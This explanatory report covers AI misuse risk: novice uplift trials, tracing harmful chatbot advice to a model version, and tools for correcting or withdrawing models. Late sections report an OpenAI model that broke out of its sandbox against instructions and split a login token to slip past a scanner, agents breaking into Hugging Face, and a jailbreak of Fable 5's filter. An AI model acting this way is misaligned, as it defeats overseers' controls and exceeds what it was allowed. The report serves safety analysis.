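| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | 153 novices, 8 weeks | Internet only | 5.2% finished, against 6.6%; pooled effect about 1.4 times | 0.74 to 2.62 times |
| Zhang, Knight and colleagues, computer-based biology | 57 novices, up to 13 hours a task | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate | 2.63 to 6.87 times |
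| Anthropic, written plans | 18 trained biologists, 16 hours | Internet only | Better plans, none complete | Significant, but only 6 people without the model |
| Aguirre and colleagues, hacking | 157 novices and technical people, about 8 hours | No AI | On the easiest challenge, 18 points more novices and 5 points more technical people finished | Mostly not significant |

### Why trial results are hard to apply

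Novices are easier to recruit for trials than experts, and it matters whether a model could turn an ordinary person into a capable attacker. But the people closest to being able to cause a catastrophe already have training. A model might save a trained biologist weeks of reading without teaching any new manual skill, and a trial of novices cannot measure that. No published trial appears to have compared experts' laboratory work with and without a model.

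The tasks are also only proxies, and they can make an attack look easier or harder than it is. Hong and colleagues provided the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention, and their volunteers never had to join the steps into one project. Both conditions made the tasks easier than a real attack. But a determined attacker can spend years on a plan, while these volunteers had eight weeks and those in the hacking trial had about eight hours. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of actual risk, which would also need to include how many people want to attack and what they can already do.

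Even the reason for the laboratory trial's result may be in doubt, though many people read the result as proof that hands-on skill is the real barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the trial's chats and notebooks for one planning step that needed no hands-on skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having got this step right, and 12 of them went on to succeed at the laboratory work. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the bench from 21% to as high as 41%. Some of the failures were due to bad advice from the models, though the 2026 models the researchers checked no longer made several of those mistakes.

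The most serious limit is that a trial takes months and its models are soon out of date. RAND published its hacking trial on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Code, running models available in April, had solved every challenge from the trial in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The user needed no knowledge of hacking. The retest had no comparison group, and the target systems had no defenders, so it does not show how often real attacks would succeed. But it means that the trial's finding of "no significant uplift" was already a poor guide to what a novice could do when the trial was published.

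The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete reliably, measured by how long they take an expert, was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the tasks become about three times as long in eight months, roughly the time between the trial's models and the retest's. Publication is even slower in medical research, where *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months earlier.

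Repeating a trial's tasks with each new model is inexpensive and can show a provider that an old result is out of date. It cannot measure uplift by itself because it doesn't test people using the model. This matters less as agents do more of the work. In the computer-based biology study, models working alone often outperformed the novices who were using them.

### How much a lack of attacks proves

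Some people doubt that this kind of misuse is an urgent problem. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards against AI-designed biological weapons sufficient. Some also argue that hundreds of millions of people have had capable chatbots for years, so if the models made terrible attacks much easier, somebody would have carried one out by now.

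The absence of successful attacks is evidence that a model doesn't help attackers, and its strength depends on how many people try. Suppose that five people a year seriously attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success without AI, and that a model would triple that chance to 3%. The probability that all ten attempts over two years fail is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, if the model doesn't help, and 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, if it triples the chance. Two years without a successful attack are therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the model doesn't help. Someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should then put the probability that it doesn't help at 55%.

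With 5,000 attempts a year, the same tripling would raise the expected number of successes from 50 to 150, and a year without a visible rise would almost rule it out. An absence of successful attacks is also stronger evidence if a model encourages people to try. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most at the start of a challenge, perhaps partly by motivating them to continue. If the model doubled the number of attempted attacks as well as tripling the chance of success, two years without a successful attack would raise the 55% to about 62%.

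Both figures are valid only if the model was equally capable throughout, so they are little help in judging one released last month. They also depend on a successful attack being noticed by everyone. That is reasonable for an epidemic, although investigators might still not learn that AI had played a part. Counting is more promising for hacking, where attempts are common, and Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious activity. It could show whether attacks rise along with known misuse, but an attack made with an open-weight model would be recorded without any link to AI.

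## Tracing a harmful output to the model and version that produced it

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can add ibuprofen for his knee. The chatbot says yes, and two weeks later he is in hospital with internal bleeding. An investigator has to find out whether the advice came from an AI, which model and version gave it, and whether it caused the bleeding. Each question needs its own evidence. The woman's screenshot may show that a chatbot gave the advice without identifying the version. Even if the provider's log identifies the version, the man may have bled because he had been taking twice his prescribed dose of warfarin for a month.

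The provider needs to know which model version produced the harmful advice to decide what to repair, estimate how many other people may have received the same advice, and check whether a later update has already removed the fault.

### The record an investigator needs

| Item | What it tells an investigator | How it goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Where to find the conversation in the logs | An outside app sends everyone's requests from its own account |
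| Time | Which version and which service faults were live | The user crops it out of a screenshot |
| Model snapshot | Which exact weights answered | The provider updates the model without renaming it |
| System prompt | Which standing instructions the model had | The provider or app developer edits it and keeps no copy |
| Tools and permissions | What the model could read, change or delete | The user changes the settings afterwards |
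| Memory | Which earlier chats shaped the answer | The user or the product deletes or rewrites it |
| Sampling settings | How much chance affected the wording | Most apps never show them |

Sampling settings matter because a model picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a safe answer on one attempt and a dangerous one on another. If a version gives the dangerous answer once in 500 attempts on average, an investigator who asks 200 times has about a two-in-three chance of never seeing it (0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). Failing to reproduce an answer is therefore weak evidence that the version never gave it, especially if the investigator lacks the original system prompt and memory.

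The permissions a user gives a model can matter as much as the model's version. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying the deletions happened most often when users had given the coding agent full access to their computer without the usual protections. The model tried to set up a temporary folder and deleted the user's home folder by mistake. A complaint that named only the model would have left out the settings that allowed the mistake to do so much damage.

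### How the details disappear

Providers change models and how they run them without notice, as Parikh (2026) points out in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*. Anyone testing an older model is therefore testing it as the provider runs it now. After OpenAI changed GPT-5.2 Instant in February, a complaint naming that model could have referred to its behaviour before or after the change.

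Many products also choose a model automatically for each request, and the user may see only the product's name. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* quotes Windsurf's terms, which let the coding tool use OpenAI or Anthropic models "independent of user selection" for jobs such as summarising. A mistake in a summary could come from a model the user never chose.

When someone uses a model through a third-party app, the model's provider may see the app's account but not the person. The app's developer may also control the data. According to Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the business customer is responsible for personal data that Anthropic processes on its behalf, so an injured person would have to start with that business.

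Some resellers may not provide the model they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 undocumented services that sell access to well-known models, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They tested 24 interfaces from three of these services, and 11 failed a check of model identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own interface but only about 37% through the resellers. If the woman's chatbot used such a service, she might blame Gemini for another model's advice. She might also find nobody to ask for records, because the individuals running 15 of the 17 services did not clearly identify themselves.

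Logs also expire. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and a family connects an illness with a chatbot after three months, only the user's own copy remains. Even that copy may not identify the model, as Moore and colleagues found for nearly half of their participants. A screenshot usually contains less than a log and may omit an earlier message in which the user told the chatbot to agree with everything.

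### What technical aids can identify

Some providers offer dated snapshots, which are model names that include a date and refer to fixed weights. A business that uses one can tell which weights produced an answer, but the provider can still change the hardware, the software that runs the model and the filters around it. People using a chat app usually can't choose a snapshot.

Other tools test whether an interface serves the model it claims to serve. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies models by asking them for obscure numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge. A model often repeats the same answer, right or wrong, where other models give different ones, so its answers work as a fingerprint. The test caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model among 16 commercial models. It raised no false alarms when the researchers compared each of the 16 with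 itself, but so few checks can only rule out a false-alarm rate above about 17%, at 95% confidence. Another 28 checks on newer and older models in September also produced no false alarms, which lowers that limit to about 7% for all 44 checks combined.

Fang, Feng and colleagues checked 28 interfaces sold by resellers and flagged seven, six of which were sold as Claude models. They stress that a flag shows only that the answers don't match the reference, so finding out why takes other evidence.

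Investigators often have to distinguish a version from the one just before it, which is the hardest comparison for such tests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how improbable each answer would be if the claimed model had written it. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. Across 26 honest services, it falsely flagged a service at most 6.9% of the time. With 200 requests, it usually detected a service that secretly answered 10% of requests with a different model. In one setting, however, the substitute was the previous release of the same size, running on its developer's own platform. The test never detected this substitute when it answered 10% of requests, and detected it 7% of the time when it answered 25%.

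Tests based on wording can also wrongly indicate that an honest provider has substituted another model. *AgentProv* (2026) therefore compares which tools an agent chooses in set situations, and in its evaluation it told apart the two model versions in all 630 pairs.

All these tests identify the model behind an interface on the day of the test. An audit in June can't establish which model answered a question in March unless somebody also ran the test in March. Regular testing could show when a model's behaviour changed, even if the provider announced nothing, and it can be cheap. Parikh ran fixed questions on models from many companies at a median cost of three cents per model. The tests need to cover the surrounding software too. In Parikh's small trial, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies in Google's coding tool and in all six in another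 tool.

Developers can also mark their models. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes training models to state their name and version, hiding patterns in the weights of open models, and building distinctive word choices into generated text. A pattern in the weights could show that a copy seized from a suspect's computer came from a particular release. Marks in text are less dependable, because simple editing can remove them and other people can forge them. The woman in the example has no reason to remove a mark, but the mark would have to encode the version, and a three-sentence answer may be too short for that.

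Researchers have proposed giving agents verifiable digital identities and giving each running copy a separate identifier. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge whether these will work at scale. AI Frontiers points out that people can copy, split or merge agents, so one identifier could cover several of them. An identifier might have helped Hugging Face trace the July break-in sooner, but agents that evade their operator's controls might not carry a valid one.

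### Service faults that look like a worse model

In August and early September 2025, Claude's users complained that its answers had got worse. The faults were in the infrastructure, not in the model's weights. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error, a misconfiguration that corrupted some answers, and a fault in the software that prepares the model to run on Google's chips. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

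According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August but affected few requests until the end of the month. Anthropic fixed it on 4 September. On 12 September, 38 days after the fault began, the company announced that it had found the root causes of the complaints.

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Willison quotes the company on two other obstacles in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Engineers also could not examine many of the faulty answers, because privacy rules limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

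Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code's quality in spring 2026 to three changes in the product.

| Change | Started | Corrected | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

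Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its staff were using different builds of Claude Code from its customers, as InfoQ (2026) reports, and an unrelated change in how the program displayed reasoning hid the deletion bug in most sessions. Customers who used the same models through the API were unaffected. Comparing a model's behavior in the product and through the API is therefore a good way to tell a product fault from a model fault. Comparing only Claude Code users before and after the changes would have wrongly suggested that the model was at fault.

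OpenAI had less success explaining complaints about its coding agent, Codex. On 31 October 2025, it reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that it had found no single large cause, only smaller ones such as slightly worse results on some older hardware. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch dates another fault, caused by a security measure in the program that users install, to a release on 1 October. He reported the cause to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, 99 days after that release.

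### Comparing complaints about two versions

Suppose a provider gives two versions of a model to equal numbers of people, who use them equally, and receives 9 complaints about version A and 21 about version B. If the versions are equally harmful and their users equally likely to complain, each complaint is like a coin toss. The probability that at least 21 of the 30 concern B is

[C(30,21) + C(30,22) + … + C(30,30)] / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.021

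where C(30,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* complaints out of 30. A split at least this lopsided towards B would therefore occur about 2% of the time.

This does not mean there is a 2% chance that the versions are equally harmful. The figure also holds only if the provider was looking for this particular difference. If it compared two identical versions on 20 unrelated kinds of complaint, the chance of at least one such split towards B would be about 35%.

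Publicity could produce the same numbers. Suppose each version harms 300 people, and 3% of those harmed by A complain, giving 9 complaints. If a newspaper story about B raises that share to 7% for B, the provider receives 21 complaints about B. The coin-toss calculation can't distinguish this from B harming more than twice as many people.

The dates of the complaints can help. If they split 5 and 5 between the two versions before the story and 4 and 16 afterwards, publicity is the more likely explanation. If they split 4 and 11 before and 5 and 10 afterwards, publicity explains little, although 15 complaints are too few to settle the matter. It is better to ask both versions the same questions many times, with the same system prompt and tools, and count the dangerous answers, because that count doesn't depend on who complains.

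Users who name the wrong version in a complaint can obscure a difference between versions. Suppose 5 complaints are really about version A and 25 are about version B, but one in five names the wrong version. Four of A's complaints and five of B's are then recorded under A, so the provider sees 9 for A and 21 for B.

### Why origin does not settle cause

Even if B is more harmful, the provider can't tell from this which injuries it caused. Suppose that B raises the rate of serious bleeding from 10 to 15 per 100,000 among people who ask it about medicines. A third of the cases among those people would not have happened without B's extra risk, but the logs can't show which ones. The log can prove that B told the woman ibuprofen was safe, but to judge whether the advice caused her father's bleeding, an investigator would also need to know whether he took the ibuprofen, how much and for how long,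 what his warfarin tests showed, and whether he would have taken it anyway.

If versions A and B give the same wrong answer equally often, B's advice may still have caused this man's bleeding, but going back to A would not protect the next patient. The timing of harm across many users is also ambiguous, as the Vanderbilt psychosis cases showed.

### What investigators can demand, and the cost to privacy

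In a US civil suit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and the court can penalise a company that destroys records after it should have expected a lawsuit. The police can seek a warrant for records. Neither a lawsuit nor a warrant can recover a log that the provider deleted on its normal schedule before anyone complained.

A court can order a company to stop deleting records, but the order may affect many people outside the dispute. In the *New York Times* copyright suit against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to delete.

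MINT Lab (2026) describes a proposed US measure that would require large developers to report certain incidents within 15 days. If ordered, they would also have to preserve model weights and telemetry (automatic records of how a system ran) and submit to an audit or forensic review. The triggers include loss of control and unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. One man's bleeding would not qualify, and an order issued months later could come after the data was gone.

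GovAI argues for its proposed rules on keeping data and identifying agents by noting that voluntary investigations of recent incidents produced useful lessons but left important questions unanswered because of their limited scope. Investigators could answer more of these questions if the data were kept and they had access to it. A forum proposal, *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, recommends that a company spend the first six hours preserving evidence, before a preferred explanation becomes the official account.

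Keeping every conversation would make tracing easier, but it would also create a record of people's illnesses, debts and quarrels that could be stolen or demanded by lawyers. Bengio and colleagues warn that broad tracking of models could become surveillance of legitimate research. Central registries of agent identifiers could also expose what the agents' owners do.

A provider could avoid much of this by storing the technical details of each answer separately from the conversation. It could record the time, the snapshot, a code for the system prompt, the tools, the sampling settings and the hardware, and keep these for several years while deleting conversations sooner. The woman could then send in her copy of the chat with its reference number, and the provider could identify the version without having kept what she asked. Some risk would remain, because even a list of times shows when somebody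 used a chatbot. The details would also be of little use if neither side had kept the conversation.

Users can also choose to share a faulty conversation. During its 2025 investigation, OpenAI improved the feedback command in Codex, which let engineers trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. With this and other new tools, they began sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Such reports depend on the user noticing a problem, so they don't help when someone in the middle of a delusion sees nothing to report.

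A provider can analyse conversations in bulk to look for patterns that users don't report. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes a tool that publishes findings only about groups large and varied enough to hide individuals. A separate version for safety work can link results to accounts, but only a small number of authorised staff can see them. When outside researchers studied Claude's use, Anthropic gave them only counts and descriptions of groups of conversations. Such counts could show that one model version gives dangerous medical advice more often than another, but not what it told the woman about her father's ibuprofen.

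## What can be undone after release, and what cannot

Once an investigator has traced dangerous medical advice to one model version, the provider can stop the model from repeating it. But this does not help a man who followed the advice and is already in hospital with internal bleeding. Even a provider that corrects its models within hours may have no way to help the people already harmed.

### The tools for correcting a model

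*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists ways to restrict a model after release, adapted from incident response practices in cybersecurity. Four of its five groups limit who can use the model, how often, with which features and for what purposes. The fifth is shutdown. Since then, providers have also relied on editing the system prompt and going back to an earlier version, which the list barely covers.

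| Tool | What it can fix | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt change | Bad instructions, and sometimes tone | One evening for OpenAI's stopgap in April 2025 |
| Filter | Requests and answers of a recognisable kind | Up to 18 days for Anthropic's new hacking filter in June 2026 |
| Account ban | Abuse by one person or group | Moments, but finding the abuser can take months |
| Feature limit | Harm that depends on a tool, heavy use or long sessions | Probably hours or days, since it needs no training |
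| Rollback | Faults that a recent version introduced | About a day for GPT-4o |
| Retraining | Faults in the weights | Weeks or months |
| Withdrawal | Any fault, but only on the provider's own service | Hours to carry out, sometimes months to decide |

A prompt change reaches every new conversation at once, whether it fixes a fault or introduces one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept raising false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). On 7 July an update accidentally restored some old instructions, and Grok began posting antisemitic messages. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI paused the chatbot. The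 company removed the old instructions and published the new prompt. A few days later Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's answers through the prompt without success, and blamed the underlying model, as Maginative reported.

Filters block certain requests or answers without changing the model. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) distinguishes signatures, which are fixed patterns that a company can release quickly, from learned detectors. Learned detectors take longer to release because an update can change what they block in unexpected ways, and security companies have broken customers' critical systems with false alarms.

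Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way round its safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A filter therefore works much better if the provider also notices people who keep trying. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

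Anthropic launched Fable with a deliberately overbroad filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update on 7 August, 59 days after launch, cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. The broad filter's mistakes were repairable, since a student who couldn't get a lab result explained lost only some time. If the filter had started too narrow, no later update could have taken back help with a weapon.

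Users also can't report a filter's false alarms if they don't know the filter exists. Fable launched with a hidden restriction on helping people develop frontier language models. After criticism, Anthropic made the restriction visible and apologised, according to Fortune (2026).

A ban removes an abuser without affecting other users, but banned people can come back. The Tumbler Ridge attacker had a second ChatGPT account, and the operator of the virus researchers' platform returned to Claude within days. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest a list of approved users who keep access when everyone else loses it, which requires a provider to already know who its customers are. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone. By the end of the month it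 had restored Mythos to a government-approved group of American organisations, and it restored Fable for everyone on 1 July.

Feature limits include capping hourly requests, shortening sessions and removing tools. In a scenario that O'Brien and colleagues invented, a company raises its hourly cap and accidentally makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, and political operatives use them to destabilise a small country. The company then restores the old cap for everyone except customers such as emergency services. The scenario is useful because the model itself never changes. Limits can also hurt the users they are meant to protect, as grieving posts on Reddit suggested when Character.AI restricted teenagers.

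Rolling back an update requires a sound earlier version, and it is harder with agents than with chatbots. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies should test the rollback procedure in advance, because an agent's stored memories and tools may not work with the older version. The agent may also have changed other people's systems before the rollback. A company can correct some of its agent's actions, for example by refunding a wrong payment, but it can't unsend a confidential email. The paper recommends identifying irreversible actions before switching an update on, and controlling them more strictly.

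Retraining can correct faults in a model's weights, but it may only hide a dangerous ability. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that knowledge is difficult to remove once a model has learned it. A user who bypasses the training may still get the answer.

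Withdrawal comes last in the table because companies are slowest to decide on it. Ziosi and colleagues list it among the steps developers should take when other measures leave the risk unacceptable. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to do this once customers had built products on their models. Events since then suggest they were right. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after users protested, and Anthropic disabled Fable and Mythos only because the government ordered it to.

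The order gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to ITWeb Brainstorm's *Fix this code* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company later reported that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government did lift the controls after 18 days. The withdrawal also affected defenders, because many allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

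### Removing the fault and repairing the injury

All seven tools depend on the provider running the model. O'Brien and colleagues say the tools' restrictions are largely unenforceable for models with published weights. What can be undone then depends on whether the provider can still remove the fault and whether the injured people can recover.

| | People can recover from the injury | Nobody can repair the injury |
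|---|---|---|
| Provider can remove the fault | A flattering update | A death after a chatbot conversation |
| Provider cannot remove the fault | Published weights with a minor flaw | Published weights that help cause mass harm |

Most people who used OpenAI's flattering update had an irritating chatbot for a few days and then got the old one back. But the same fault can also cause harm that a rollback can't undo, for example if the chatbot's praise led someone to stop taking medication and they died.

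When a user dies after long conversations with a chatbot, the provider can retrain the model, add a filter for talk of suicide or alert a human reviewer, which may protect later users. The family of the person who died can at best get an explanation and compensation. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on the risks that remain after an organisation withdraws an AI system, proposes making a named officer responsible for those risks and for remedying the harm, because otherwise perhaps nobody will feel obliged to do so once the product is gone.

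When a model's weights are published, the provider can fix its own copy but not the copies other people have downloaded. In November 2025 Google removed its open-weight model Gemma from AI Studio, one of its own websites, after Gemma made up a claim about the US senator Marsha Blackburn. Developers could still use the model through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025), and anyone who had downloaded it still had it. Blackburn could answer the claim with a formal letter that made the news, so the harm to her was largely repairable. A private person might never learn that a copy on someone else's computer was making things up about her. Google can publish a better version, but fixes to open-weight models help only if other developers choose to adopt them (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk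 Management Framework*, 2026).

Copies of a model can remain in circulation even if its developer withdraws it within hours. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media reported that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from hosting sites significantly hinders many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can find another copy. Casper and colleagues report that gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, has more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI couldn't reverse the release of those copies as it reversed its update to GPT-4o.

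No published model is known to have helped cause mass deaths. On a smaller scale, altered open-weight image models have already caused harm in which neither the fault nor the injury can be undone. Casper and colleagues report that these models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The warning signs for biological weapons come from written tests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on questions about practical laboratory problems. The 2025 trial with 153 beginners showed that good written answers don't make a novice good at laboratory work. Tse and colleagues also expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and altering such models takes a lot of computing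 power and skill.

Providers that keep their weights private still can't recall what their models publish. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built to work alone for long periods, that took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only in the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted its results publicly on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it, one of them written by Claude Opus 4.7. The idea they copied was harmless, but a dangerous one could have spread in the same way.

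### When the first observation is the loss

Correction after release usually starts with somebody being harmed, even if everyone who is harmed reports it and the company acts on the first report. Limiting the harm to one case would be an excellent result for a rude answer, but a single engineered epidemic is already the disaster that monitoring should have prevented.

One argument is that evidence gathered after release can't replace premarket assurance where even a single event is unacceptable. O'Brien and colleagues apply this reasoning to a single answer from a model. They say a filter should automatically block instructions for designing a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. They would treat the theft of a model's weights the same way.

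Tse and colleagues point out that a developer can always open a closed model later but can't close an open-weight one. Withholding a model is much easier to reverse than releasing its weights. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. If that decision was too cautious, it caused some delay.

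### What a safe record can rule out

A model that millions of people have used without disaster may seem to have proved itself. How much it has proved depends on the number of uses. Suppose that each use has the same small chance *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance of getting through *n* uses without one is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

which falls to 5% when *np* = ln 20, or about 3. If *p* were higher than 3/*n*, a clean record would therefore have had less than a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* uses without a catastrophe, the rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

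If an AI system is used a million times without a catastrophe, the rule of three puts the catastrophe rate below 3 in a million with 95% confidence. A rate near that limit would mean about 3,000 catastrophes in the next billion uses. The true number could well be zero, but a million safe uses can't rule out 3,000. Even a billion safe uses can't rule out three catastrophes in the next billion. Showing that the expected number in the next billion is below one in a hundred would take 300 billion safe uses. A service with 800 million weekly users reaches its next billion uses in about nine days, even if each person uses it only once a week.

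The rule also assumes that *p* stays the same, but it changes. In GPT-4o's first year, each version was current for only about two months on average, and one version's safety record is evidence about the next only to the extent that the two are alike. A model can also become more capable without any change to its weights. O'Brien and colleagues mention outside tools, better prompting methods and software that turns a chatbot into an agent, all of which people may invent long after release.

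Most uses were also never dangerous, so counting them overstates the evidence that a model is safe. A million requests for recipes and homework help provide almost no evidence about the risk of an epidemic. Suppose that the million included 20 serious attempts to get help with a weapon, and that all 20 failed. Under the rule, we could then conclude only that the success rate per attempt is below 3/20, or 15%. New attackers also bring new methods. Anthropic expects that somebody will eventually find a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of a model's blocked abilities. If the trick became public, people who had failed before could succeed, so their earlier failures would not predict later results.

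The same arithmetic applies to tests before release. If experts try 1,000 times to get dangerous help from a model and fail every time, the success rate could still be 0.3% per attempt. That is 50 times lower than 15%, because all 1,000 attempts were serious. A success during testing would also have harmed nobody. But the comparison holds only if the experts are as resourceful as real attackers, and they may not be. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon's researchers found the bypass within three days of launch, though Anthropic considered it minor.

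### Near misses, interruption and resilience

The irreversibility argument is weaker if smaller failures give warning before the first catastrophe, and the failures of OpenAI's long-running model are a good example. Besides the escape to GitHub, the model got around a scanner that had blocked it in another task because its code contained a login token. It split the token into two pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the full token never appeared in the code being scanned. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had caught neither failure.

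OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reads a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. These fixes came from watching a small group of the company's own staff use the model, and the only known effect on outsiders was a contest entry.

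The lesson didn't reach the whole company, though. OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, the same day it told Hugging Face about the break-in by OpenAI's agents. It changed its practices widely only after that more serious failure. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and isolated its research systems more tightly. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were also slowing some releases and giving selected partners access first.

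Near misses also provide only limited evidence that a model is safe. Suppose that, in a million uses, five people get past every safeguard and obtain working instructions for a weapon, but none of them succeeds in an attack. If we take the rate of near misses to be exactly five per million, the only unknown is how often such a person would succeed. Five failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 45%, since at that rate all five would still fail about 5% of the time (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Multiplying 45% by five per million gives an upper limit of about 2.3 catastrophes per million uses, only slightly below the limit of 3 per million we would get just from seeing no catastrophes in a million uses.

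The limit improves only if someone measures the last step separately. If 300 people with the same instructions tried a harmless imitation of the attack and all failed, the success rate for that step would be below 1%, and the limit would fall to 50 catastrophes in the next billion uses. Near misses are much better evidence of danger, because a single escape proves that a sandbox leaks.

Catastrophes take several steps, and someone can interrupt them along the way. An attacker with good instructions still has to get materials, do the work and avoid notice. The break-in at Hugging Face partly supports this argument. Hugging Face stopped the agents before OpenAI knew of the attack, but only after they had taken private data, and OpenAI had missed several earlier chances to stop them. Someone can interrupt a step only if they see it and have the authority to act. Intruders in a company's network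 have to use machines that the company monitors, but someone growing a virus at home with advice from an open-weight model might go unnoticed until people fall ill. The steps are not independent obstacles, since the persistence that got OpenAI's model out of its sandbox also got it past the scanner.

The remaining argument is that society can limit the damage from an event it failed to prevent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute. Tse and colleagues go further by making society's resilience one of four factors in deciding how much risk is acceptable in an open release.

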